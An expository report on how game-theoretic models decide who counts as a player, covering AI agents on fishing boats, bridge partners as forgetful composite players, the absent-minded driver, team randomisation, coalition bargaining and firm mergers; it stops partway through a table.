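# Who counts as a player: drawing the boundaries of agents in games among AI systems, humans and ecosystems

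## What a player is in game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists, biologists and computer scientists all use it, and each of its models starts with a list of players. The list is obvious for two people playing chess but not in many other situations, and a model's predictions can depend on which players are listed.

Suppose four fishing boats work the same fish stock. On each boat, an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a task, decides how much to catch. Two boats use one vendor's agent and two use another's. There are four players if each boat counts as one, or perhaps two, since boats with the same software will tend to do the same thing. One could instead count the boats' owners, who keep the profit. The fish stock also reacts to everything the boats do, though hardly anyone would say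 that it makes decisions.

The case is only slightly ahead of current practice. World Fishing's *AI powers smarter fishing fleets* reports that the supplier Catchwise supports over 300 skippers with an AI platform for finding fish, and the Global Seafood Alliance describes a model from another company, GreenFish, that forecasts fishing grounds. The skippers still make the decisions there, but in simulations AI agents already do. Researchers define the players in these simulations differently, even for the same lake. Several groups use GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to see whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every agent in a team runs on the same model, but each counts as a separate fisherman, and one of the measures is the inequality between them.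 In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent's reward is its own catch, and the fish are a single number in the environment. The algorithm in *Kant-Q* (2026) learns one action for all the agents, so they all catch the same amount.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a strategic game as a set of players and, for each player, a set of possible actions and a preference relation over action profiles, which are lists of one action per player. Game theorists usually write preferences as payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. In the simplest games only the order of these numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 20, 1 describe the same preferences. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the numbers matter too. A strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have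 to choose. If each player moves once, without seeing the others' moves, a strategy is just an action.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects and can convict both of a minor offence, but need a confession for the major one. Each suspect may stay quiet or "fink", that is, confess and implicate the other. A suspect who finks alone goes free while the other takes the full sentence. If both fink, both serve a moderate one. With Osborne's payoffs (player 1's first in each cell):

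| | Player 2: Quiet | Player 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: Fink | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. If both players stay quiet, either can go from 2 to 3 by finking. If only one finks, the quiet one can go from 0 to 1 by finking too. The only equilibrium is for both to fink, which gives each 1, although each would get 2 if both stayed quiet. Because the definition considers only changes that a player makes alone, testing for equilibrium requires knowing which changes a single player can make, and that depends on who the players are.

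Theorists draw games with an order of moves as trees. Each point in the tree where somebody moves "belongs to exactly one player", according to MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024). Textbooks group the points that a player can't tell apart into an "information set". This report uses the plainer term "decision point" for an information set, which is a place in a game where a player makes one choice based on one body of information. The prisoner's dilemma has two decision points, one for each player. If player 2 could see player 1's move before choosing, she would have two decision points, one for each move she might see, and the game would have three.

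### The list comes first

These definitions don't explain how a modeller should choose the set of players. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, call the player the "basic entity" of all game-theoretic models and allow it to be an individual or a group making a decision. They sort models into types "once we define the set of players", and they explicitly leave the art of fitting a model to a real situation to other books.

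In Hotelling's model of elections, which Osborne describes, the players are the candidates, who choose policies. The citizens have favourite policies and vote, but are not players. The modeller fixes their behaviour with a rule (vote for the candidate whose policy is closest to your favourite), so they enter the game only through the candidates' payoffs. Being human, having preferences and taking part are therefore not enough to make someone a player.

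The list of players can also grow. In a Bayesian game, players are unsure of each other's characteristics and receive signals about them. To define equilibrium, Osborne treats every pair of a player and a signal as a separate player. In his worked example, player 2 may receive either of two signals, so the two-player game becomes a three-player one. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) introduced a similar "agent normal form", which assigns each decision point to a separate decision-maker with the original player's payoff. Selten considered it a more adequate representation of games with perfect recall (games where no player forgets anything) than the ordinary payoff table. Both methods change only how the game is represented, and each original player is still one person.

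### What a player has to be able to do

Don Ross's *Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences, and players as the agents involved in a game. An economically rational player can rank outcomes by what they contribute to its welfare and work out which sequences of actions probably lead to which outcomes. It then chooses the available actions that yield its most-preferred outcomes, given what the other players do.

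Ross is explicit that this need not involve thinking. An agent chooses an action if it takes that action when an alternative was available, and its disposition to do so may come from natural, cultural or market selection. A modeller might also define "welfare" differently for different agents, using income per head for a country and expected evolutionary fitness for an animal. Ross's examples of agents are "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country". Aumann's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) adds computers and plants, and Osborne and Rubinstein mention a game-theoretic explanation of tongue length in bees and tube length in flowers. Lacking a human mind therefore does not exclude an AI agent from being a player.

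Something passive, in the sense that it does not respond to others' plans, is not a player. Ross imagines a traveller choosing between three bridges: a safe one, one where falling rocks kill with a probability of 10%, and one where cobras strike with a probability of 20%. The traveller needs only those probabilities to choose. The cobras are alive and presumably want things, but they do not adjust to the traveller's plans, so in this problem they are no more players than the rocks are. If a gunman on the far bank is trying to guess which bridge the traveller will take, the problem becomes a game.

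This test works fairly well for checking a proposed player, but it is much less useful for deciding what to propose. Ross notes that many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson and treat "agents maximise their utility" as true by definition, so an agent is any entity that can be accurately described as maximising a utility function. A single boat, the pair of boats from one vendor, or the company that owns one of them may each fit that description. Ross also treats rational agency as a matter of degree, so modelling something as an agent is useful to the extent that it chooses by what seems best for its purposes. A candidate and a larger one that contains it can both pass, and the test does not settle which to include as a player.

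### Choosing, knowing and gaining

Deciding who counts as a player is hard partly because the word covers three roles. In chess, the same person picks the move, sees the board, and wins or loses. In other settings, different parties can fill these roles.

Suppose a woman has an AI agent book her a flight. The agent chooses the flight, but the woman, who is its principal (the person it acts for), gains or loses from the choice. A modeller can treat the two as a single player with the agent's choices and the woman's payoff, but this assumes that the agent picks what she would want. If it might not, perhaps because its developer rewarded it for something slightly different, the modeller has to consider giving the agent its own payoff.

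Decision-makers can share a goal but have different information. Suppose an owner sends out two boats, one at dawn and one at noon, each with its own sonar and no radio. There is one profit to maximise, but the noon skipper does not know what the dawn skipper saw. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) works through several small examples with two deciders, Alice and Bob. In one, Bob sees how a coin lands and then makes his move, after which Alice sees both the coin and Bob's move. The paper notes that Alice and Bob may belong to the same player or to two different players. The pattern of information is the same either way, so it cannot by itself show whether they are one player or two. Treating the two boats as one player has the odd consequence that the player lacks perfect recall, since at noon it no longer has what it knew at dawn.

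A river can be harmed but, unlike an AI agent, it makes no choices. When a factory drains its waste into the water, the river loses fish and plants. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example in which the level of fishing depends on pollution and pollution depends on the level of fishing. In the competitive analysis, each fisher takes the pollution as given, while in the game-theoretic analysis each fisher considers their own contribution to it. Both analyses treat pollution as a quantity that depends on what people do. Harm to the river affects the prediction only if some player's payoff includes it. Adding the river as a player with a single possible action would not change the prediction, because a player with no alternative action automatically satisfies the equilibrium condition.

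### The boundary as a grouping

Once the roles are separated, the problem of drawing the boundary can be stated exactly. The decision points are fixed, including the options at each and what the decider knows there. Each decision point belongs to exactly one group, and each group has a payoff. The groups are the players, so drawing the boundary means choosing the grouping and the payoffs.

Heymann and colleagues define what they call a game in product form by starting with single deciders, each with a set of actions and a body of information. They then sort the deciders into non-empty groups that do not overlap, which are the players, and attach preferences to each group. They report that Kuhn's 1953 account of game trees uses the opposite order, dividing the moves among the players first and then dividing each player's moves into information sets. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to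 Open Games with Agency* (2021), the structure of choices and rewards can be described with the players left implicit, and the players are added afterwards as labels on strategies and rewards.

In *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, Buchholtzer and De Lara (2025) model an electricity supplier that sets peak and off-peak prices at the start of the year and a consumer who decides each day how much power to use. That makes 366 decisions. They put the supplier's one decision in one group and the consumer's 365 in another, and give each group an objective and a belief about everything outside anyone's control, such as the weather. If the consumer might face a high or a low price on a given day, they count one decider for that day, while Kuhn's tree has two decision points. They find it clear that there are only two actors, and for most purposes it is. But if one member of the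 household ran the heating on weekdays and another at weekends, and they disagreed about the bills, three groups would describe the same 366 decisions better.

Grouping agents into players and assigning payoffs are separate choices, and either can change the result. If a gang boss dictates what both suspects in the earlier example do, there is one player with two decision points. A boss who wants the highest total payoff has both suspects stay quiet, since their payoffs then total 4 rather than 3 or 2. Adding the payoffs assumes that they measure something that adds up, which a bare ranking does not guarantee. A boss who cares only about suspect 1 has suspect 1 fink and suspect 2 stay quiet, so the prediction changes even though the grouping is the same.

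In another of Osborne's games, changing only how decisions are grouped into players changes the equilibria. Two players each pick B or C. They get 1 each if both pick B, 2 each if both pick C, and nothing if they differ. If they don't randomise, there are two equilibria, both picking B and both picking C. The first is worse, but it is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. If a single player with the same payoff made both choices, only C with C would be an equilibrium, because that player could change both choices at once.

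Even in a single season of the fishery, with one decision per boat, there are 15 ways to group the four boats into players, from four separate players to one fleet. Grouping them by vendor is one of three ways to make two pairs. Most of the 15 groupings are silly, but the mathematics doesn't exclude them. Anyone who treats two boats as one player must also specify whether that player's payoff is the boats' combined catch, the owners' profit or the vendor's fees.

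The scheme has limits. No decision point can belong to two players, so a committee's decision must be modelled either as one choice or as a set of separate votes. Every player must also have at least one decision point, so a river can be a player only if somebody's decisions count as the river's. This is roughly what happens when a court appoints a guardian for it.

The terms "coalition", "legal person" and "moral patient" are easy to confuse with "player". A coalition is a set of players who act together by agreement but remain separate players, each with its own payoff. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue. A company can be a single legal person even if each department is a player in a model of its internal politics. A moral patient, such as a newborn, is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, whether or not it has any decision to make.

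## Several deciders treated as one player

Bridge is the standard example of several people modelled as one player. Four people play, North and South against East and West, and partners win or lose together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, treated each pair as a single player, which makes bridge a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each pair is a composite player, meaning one player in the model with several parts that make its choices.

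In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn showed that treating two bridge partners as one player makes that player forgetful. The North-South player sees North's thirteen cards when North bids, but only South's thirteen when South bids. This composite player "forgets" a hand whenever the turn passes from one partner to the other, though neither person has forgotten anything. Game theorists still model bridge this way. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) uses a forgetful player to represent partners who can't tell each other what they hold.

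### Forgetting and randomising

A player has perfect recall if, for any two positions it cannot tell apart, it went through the same decision points and took the same actions on the way to each. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. Gimbert and colleagues distinguish several kinds of imperfect recall. A player may forget its own earlier action, or something it saw, as the bridge pair does. It may also lose track of whether it has already moved, which theorists call absentmindedness.

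Recall affects how a player can randomise. A player using a mixed strategy picks one complete plan at random before play starts and follows it, while a player using a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision point. Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, since each can produce any pattern of play that the other can. Heymann and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous choices, such as an offer of any size between 0 and 1, and also prove that the equivalence requires perfect recall.

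Partners need a coin that both can see to play a mixed strategy, whereas each tosses their own to play a behaviour strategy.

Suppose an adversary secretly picks left or right, and two partners who can't talk each name a side. The partners score 1 if both name the adversary's side, and 0 otherwise. The adversary wants them to fail and knows their plan, but not how any coin they use will land.

If the partners share a fair coin, both can name left on heads and right on tails, and they win half the time whichever side the adversary picked. They can't guarantee more, because any pair of answers is right at most half the time against an adversary who picks a side by tossing a separate fair coin.

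Suppose the partners have no shared coin, and partner 1 names left with probability p and partner 2 with probability q. They win with probability pq if the adversary picked left and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the adversary picked right, so the adversary will choose the side with the smaller probability. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. The two probabilities therefore cannot both exceed 1/4, so the partners can secure at most 1/4, which they get if each tosses a fair coin.

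Von Stengel and Koller introduced the general version of this solution in 1997 as the team-maxmin equilibrium. In the definition given in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), a team of players with identical payoffs faces one adversary, and each member randomises separately so as to make the team's worst-case average payoff as large as possible. Von Stengel and Koller proved that no Nash equilibrium of the game is better for the team. Some can be much worse. If both partners always name left and the adversary always picks right, the partners get 0, yet neither can gain by switching alone, because they win only when both are right. (Some theorists get rid of such outcomes by having each partner ask what "we" should do.)

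The gap between 1/2 and 1/4 is the largest possible for a game of this size. Schulman and Vazirani showed in 2019 that a team's loss from separate randomising can reach (1 − V)(1 − m^(1 − k)), a result restated in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023). Here V is the value of the game with correlated play, k is the number of members and m is the geometric mean of the number of strategies per member. With V = 1/2, k = 2 and m = 2, this comes to 1/4, exactly the loss in the example. A third partner would raise the loss to 3/8, since three separate coins all land on the right side only one time in eight. In games with several moves, the worst-case inefficiency can grow without limit as the game tree grows, according to *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017).

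A team can also be a single agent who controls several resources that cannot communicate. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to this case, with security problems as the intended application. An example would be a harbour authority with two patrol boats and no radio link between them.

A modeller might want to count the pair as one player but let it toss only separate coins. The game then has no Nash equilibrium. If the partners and the adversary all toss fair coins, the pair wins 1/4 of the time. As one player, however, the pair can change both answers at once, and it would win 1/2 of the time by always naming left twice. The adversary would respond by always picking right, the pair would switch to right, and the cycle would continue without end. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a penalty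 kick. The shooter chooses a direction before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and gets a proper shot only if the two agree. The game has an equilibrium again if the shooter can draw a whole plan at random in advance, but the paper excludes such plans because following one would amount to a form of memory.

With the same three choices, the equilibria therefore depend on whether the partners are one player and whose coin they toss. There can be an equilibrium worth 1/2 to the partners, equilibria worth 1/4 and 0, or no equilibrium.

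### One player per decision point

At the opposite extreme, a modeller can split each player into a separate agent for every decision point, as Selten's agent normal form (the "agent form") does. Kuhn had already mentioned this idea in 1953, though Heymann and colleagues report that he did so mainly to make the mathematics easier to picture.

Treating one decision-maker with perfect recall as a separate decider at each decision point is harmless. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe the reason as a "no single improvement" property. A plan is optimal if changing only one choice would not help at any decision point, including those the plan would never reach. The decision-maker can therefore check a plan one choice at a time.

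With imperfect recall, a bad plan can pass this check. In one of their examples, a person goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. Going right both times is best, but going left both times also passes, because changing only one of the choices doesn't help. The person's earlier and later selves are stuck in the same way as the partners who both name left.

### The absent-minded driver

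A harder case arises when a player can reach the same decision point twice. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

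If he can't randomise, he can't get home, because a plan to exit takes him off at the first junction and a plan to continue takes him to the motel. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each junction, which gives an average payoff of 4/3.

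| Probability of exiting at each junction | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4/3 (about 1.33) |
| 1/2 | 5/4 (1.25) |
| 5/9 | 32/27 (about 1.19) |
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

If he sets off with the best plan, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so over many trips 3/5 of his junction visits are to the first. Suppose that when he comes to a junction, he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first and thinks he can reset his exit probability both here and at any later junction. His best choice is then to exit with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 1.8, against 1.6 for the original plan. He has learned nothing that would justify the change, since he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. If he always exited with probability 2/3, he would average only 1. The only exit probability he would never want to revise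 is 5/9, which has a lower average payoff than the plan he made in the bar.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, and should take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Exiting now yields 0 if this is the first junction and 4 if it is the second, an average of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing at the first junction takes him to the second, where following the plan yields an average of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing at the second yields 1, so the average from continuing now is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

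Itzhak Gilboa removed the planning stage and replaced the driver with two players, equally likely to come first, who take each other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium in which both behave alike, each exits with probability 1/3. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, there is also an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues comes first and they get 4, and otherwise they get 0, for an average of 2. The real driver cannot get 2, because he can't behave differently at two junctions that he can't tell apart, so splitting him into two players gives him an option he doesn't have.

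Piccione and Rubinstein are not persuaded that any of the replies is the only correct one. They agree that the driver should stick to the plan, but they see no reason to rule out in advance that he could reconsider more than his next action. They find it just as mysterious that he should think a change of mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

The answer depends on whether a decision at one junction also changes what happens at the other. This is hard to settle for a lone driver but often clear for an organisation. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell's 1957 work with an older reading, in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organisation whose members share its interests and act at different moments on simple instructions. A head office that writes one rule for every branch controls all the junctions at once and should choose 1/3, whereas an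 employee who departs from the rule changes only one branch.

If a model assumes that members of an organisation "cannot communicate", it also needs to specify which messages they cannot send. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, an officer in the field can see the enemy but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer. He may still be able to tell the artillery officer whether to open fire. A model that rules out both messages will underestimate what the pair can do.

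### One arena, several groupings

In all these cases the decisions stay the same while the modeller changes who makes them. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, by Capucci and colleagues, builds this into the mathematics by dividing an "open game with agency" into an arena and its players. The arena is a function that turns a full set of strategies into rewards. A player is a rule for selecting among strategies given what each would yield, usually by taking the highest payoff.

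A modeller regroups the players by assigning each one to a new player. If North and South both become "North-South", the new player's strategies are all the combinations of one North strategy and one South strategy. Its reward is a pair of numbers, North's and South's, which the modeller still has to combine into one payoff, for instance by adding them when the two players share their profits.

Preferences have to come after the regrouping because, as in Osborne's game with B and C, one player who makes both choices can rule out an outcome that two separate players cannot. Capucci and colleagues show the same effect in a tree where three players each choose L or R, and the first and third always get the same reward. All three choosing L, with rewards of 1, 3 and 1, is a Nash equilibrium. If one player makes the first and third decisions, this is no longer an equilibrium, because that player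 does better by switching both to R. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, since everyone in this tree sees every earlier move. The bad outcome is an equilibrium in the three-player version because Nash equilibrium, unlike the "no single improvement" check, doesn't test choices at positions that play never reaches.

A separate operation, which Capucci and colleagues call tying, forces the same strategy at different points of the arena. Bridge partners need regrouping but not tying, since North and South may follow different rules. The absent-minded driver needs both, and Gilboa's version omits tying, which allows the extra equilibrium.

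### Instances of an AI system as one forgetful player

Traditional game theory left imperfect recall aside for decades. Part of the recent interest in it comes from AI. Software doesn't have to forget, but Tewolde and colleagues argue that designers often have reasons to make it forget, or to build it in such a way that a forgetful player describes it well. For example, the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em used simplified models of the game in which the player forgets unimportant parts of the past, which left more computing power for the present. A driving assistant that steps in when the human makes a serious mistake has to judge how good the driver is, but for privacy reasons it may not be allowed to store anything about that person.

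The remaining cases concern the boundary of a player directly. A widely distributed system may act in one place and then in another before news of the first action arrives. One AI agent may also run as several copies, none of which knows what the others have just seen. Tewolde and colleagues take an example from Kovařík and colleagues, who study testing AI agents in simulation before trusting them in the real world. The agent then has to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test. If it also can't tell the test from the real world, it is in the absent-minded driver's position.

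Treating all the instances as one player makes the game much harder to solve. For one player with perfect recall, or two with opposed interests, a computer can find the solution in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the game. With imperfect recall, deciding whether even a single player can reach a given payoff is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The driver's average payoff was the polynomial 4p − 3p², and Gimbert and colleagues prove that any polynomial can be the payoff of some one-player game with imperfect recall. Such games are hard to solve because solving them in general means maximising arbitrary polynomials.

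With several players, an equilibrium may not exist, as in the penalty kick example. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists, up to a very small error, is complete for a class of problems that researchers believe is harder than NP.

One way out is to give up some of the unity. In a "multiselves" equilibrium, the choice at each decision point is the best available while the rest of the player's behaviour stays fixed, as in the agent form. There are two versions, based on rival theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, a change at a decision point applies every time the player returns to it. Under causal decision theory, it applies only to the current visit, as Aumann, Hart and Perry proposed for the driver. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) reports that every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium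 is a causal one. Evidential and causal equilibria coincide unless a player is absentminded.

The causal version is the easiest to compute. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding such an equilibrium in a game with several players is PPAD-complete, the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. For a single player, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that these equilibria are the points where standard optimisation methods can stop, so a program can look for them by gradient descent, improving the strategy in small steps.

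However, a multiselves equilibrium can be a poor outcome for the player as a whole, such as going left twice when going right twice is better. These complexity results concern worst cases, and the driver's problem takes only a few lines to solve by hand. Still, they suggest that a system of many instances may fall well short of its joint optimum even if every instance has exactly the same goal. Finding out whether real instances share a goal requires experiments on copies of AI models.

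### What lumping requires

A modeller who wants to treat several deciders as one player first needs to check whether their payoffs give any of them a reason to abandon the joint plan. Suppose partner 1 in the guessing game also earns a private bonus of 0.6 for naming left, and the adversary picks sides at random. When the shared coin says "right", following it gives her an even chance of winning 1, worth 0.5 on average, while naming left gives her 0.6 for certain. She will ignore the coin, the partners will never win when it says "right", and a model that treats them as one player securing 1/2 will be wrong. Identical payoffs rule this problem out, but a single-player model can sometimes still be accurate when interests conflict slightly. With a bonus of 0.4, for example, she would still follow the coin.

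The deciders also need to share what they know and any randomness they use. If they don't, they can still be one player, but the model has to state what is known at each decision point, which messages get through, and whether a change of strategy in one place carries over to the others. For example, the AI agents on two fishing boats might come from one vendor and work for one owner. If the vendor sends both boats the same random number every morning, they have the shared coin. If each boat draws its own number and they have no contact at sea, they are a forgetful player at best, and in a contest like the guessing game they can count on only 1/4, compared with 1/2 if they shared the number.

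## How merging, splitting and false names change the result

Players who share a goal and can coordinate may end up with more or less by merging into one player, depending on the game. The merged player can still do whatever its members would have done separately, but the result may differ because outsiders may respond to it differently and the rules may count it once instead of counting each member.

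### Sharing a dollar

Suppose three people can share a dollar if they all agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. The usual prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would have without an agreement. Here, that product is largest when each person gets a third of the dollar.

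If two of the three merge and send one negotiator, there are only two bargainers, and each gets 1/2. The merged pair's joint share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so each member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse bargaining as a member of a group than alone, which became known as the joint-bargaining paradox. More generally, when k out of n people merge, their joint share goes from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1), which is always smaller unless everybody merges. Splitting has the opposite effect. If one of two bargainers could pass as two separate parties whose consent is needed, that bargainer's share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

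Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a group as an "institutional player" with preferences built up from those of its members. In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) raise each person's gain to the power of 1 divided by the size of that person's group, then maximise the product, so a group counts once whatever its size. For a pair and a single player, this means maximising √x × √y × z, which gives each member of the pair 1/4 and the single player 1/2. According to Chae and Heidhues, players lose by merging because the merger reduces several "rights to talk" to one, which benefits the outsiders.

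*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) allows other answers. It shows that in every solution meeting a few general conditions, such as consistency, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent α ≥ 0. The pair's share of the dollar is then 2^α/(2^α + 1), which is 1/2 if α is 0, 2/3 if α is 1 and 4/5 if α is 2. Merging therefore lowers the pair's share if α is below 1, makes no difference if α is 1 and raises it if α is above 1. The conditions don't determine α, so a modeller has to choose it by looking at how the bargaining is organised.

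Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, describes one way to organise bargaining among groups. Each group first settles on a proposal made by a randomly chosen member. One group's proposal is then selected at random, and the other groups accept or reject it. After a rejection, the talks either start again or continue without the proposer. If every group's proposal is equally likely to be selected, players lose their rights to talk by joining a group. Vidal-Puga instead makes the chance proportional to the group's size. When three players divide a dollar under this rule, each gets 1/3 whether or not two of them merge.

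Counting each member of a group creates a different problem. Vidal-Puga considers two people who must agree to share a dollar, and adds a third who contributes nothing but joins player 2. The shares become 4/12 for player 1, 7/12 for player 2 and 1/12 for the newcomer, so player 2's side gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. Vidal-Puga compares this to an everyday example from the game theorists Hart and Kurz, in which someone who says "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" may get a better deal because the other side has to convince both spouses. That seems reasonable if the spouse exists, but if player 2 made the third person up, player 2 keeps the full 2/3. Counting each group once would remove the gain from adding members to a group, but a player could still gain by posing as two groups.

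All this concerns pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues show that joining can help in other situations. Their main example is two cable operators in separate markets, each negotiating with broadcasters over carrying their signals. Merging can increase the operators' bargaining power even though the markets are independent.

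### Players inside players

A rule that works when smaller groups can also achieve something helps in comparing different situations. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It can be pictured as players entering a room one at a time, in random order. Each player receives the amount by which its arrival increases what the players in the room can get together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders. If v(S) is the amount that a set S of players can secure, and P is the set of players who arrived before player i in a given order, then player i receives v(P and i) − v(P) in that order.

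Guillermo Owen extended this in 1977 to players who belong to unions. The Owen value takes the same average, but only over the orders in which the members of each union arrive consecutively. Wiese (2011), in *Unions and unemployment benefits*, sums up the members' position as "If you take some of us, you'll have all of us." Union members form a block only when facing outsiders, so the Owen value describes players nested inside a larger one.

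Three players can arrive in six orders. Under unanimity, all three are needed to get the dollar, so the last to arrive receives it. Under majority rule, any two are enough, so the second to arrive receives it.

| Order of arrival | Who receives the dollar under unanimity | Who receives it under majority rule | Do 1 and 2 arrive together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
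| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

Without unions, all six rows count, and each player's value is 1/3 under either rule. A union of players 1 and 2 removes the last two rows. Under unanimity, player 3 receives the dollar in two of the four remaining rows, so the values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the same as in the bargaining example. Under majority rule, player 3 was decisive only in the two removed rows, so the values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. *Hedonic Games with Externalities* (Abe 2016) also reports these majority-rule values. The same union therefore lowers the values of players 1 and 2 by 1/12 each under unanimity and raises them by 1/6 each under majority rule.

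The table suggests a test for any three-player game. Without a union, a player is equally likely to arrive first, second or last. In a union of two, it arrives second half the time, and first or last a quarter of the time each. A player therefore gains by joining if it adds more, on average, when it arrives second than when it arrives first or last. The exact test compares two sums. The first is what the player adds to its partner alone plus what it adds to the outsider alone. The second is what it can get by itself plus what it adds to the other two together. If the first sum is larger, the player gains by joining, and the gain is one twelfth of the difference.

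Wiese's example of an employer and two workers passes the test. The employer needs one worker to produce a dollar's worth of goods, and a second worker adds nothing. Without a union, the employer gets 2/3 and each worker gets 1/6, because the employer can replace either worker with the other. If the workers form a union, the employer gets 1/2 and each worker gets 1/4. If the employer needed both workers, this would be the unanimity game and the union would hurt them.

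Whether two players gain by joining forces can depend on how far they trust each other, even if nothing about the outsider changes. Vidal-Puga discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which players 1 and 2 can each produce 1 alone and 2.5 together. Player 3 can produce about 2.69 alone, 3.88 with either of the others and 5.19 with both. Joining forces raises the value of players 1 and 2 from about 1.22 each to 1.25. Krasa and colleagues then suppose that the players have different information, and that 1 and 2 can't trust each other's reports enough to produce more than 2 together. With everything else unchanged, joining now lowers their value slightly, from about 1.135 each to 1.125. If members kept their rights to talk, as in Vidal-Puga's version of the bargaining, joining would raise their value in both cases.

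A union's earnings also depend on how the outsiders group themselves. In Abe's four-player majority game, where three votes win, each player starts with 1/4. If players 1 and 2 unite, they get 1/3 each and the others get 1/6 each. If players 3 and 4 then unite, everyone is back at 1/4. In another of Abe's games, one major player can win with any of three minor ones, and the minor players can win without the major one only if all three stick together. The major player starts with 1/2 and the minor ones with 1/6 each. If two minor players unite, they still get 1/6 each, while the third minor player rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and the major player falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

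Since grouping affects payoffs, players have reasons to form and leave groups. In the three-player majority game, a player who leaves a group of three on their own faces a united pair and gets nothing, while two who leave together go from 1/3 to 1/2 each. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, study a union whose members can each stay or leave. If the Owen value sets the payoffs and members switch one at a time, whenever it benefits them, they always reach a Nash equilibrium. Under some other division rules, they could leave and rejoin forever. According to Ray and Vohra (2025), economists still lack a widely applicable theory of how a group shares its gains when smaller coalitions of two or more members within it have alternatives.

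### Firms that merge

In a market, merging can be costly even if nobody negotiates. Suppose three firms with no costs sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce without seeing the others' decisions, as in a Cournot model. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. If the other firms produce R in total, a firm that produces q earns q(1 − R − q), which is highest at q = (1 − R)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/4, the price is 1/4, and each firm earns 1/16.

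Now two of them merge, which leaves two players. The equilibrium output is 1/3 each, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.

| | Three separate firms | After two merge |
|---|---|---|
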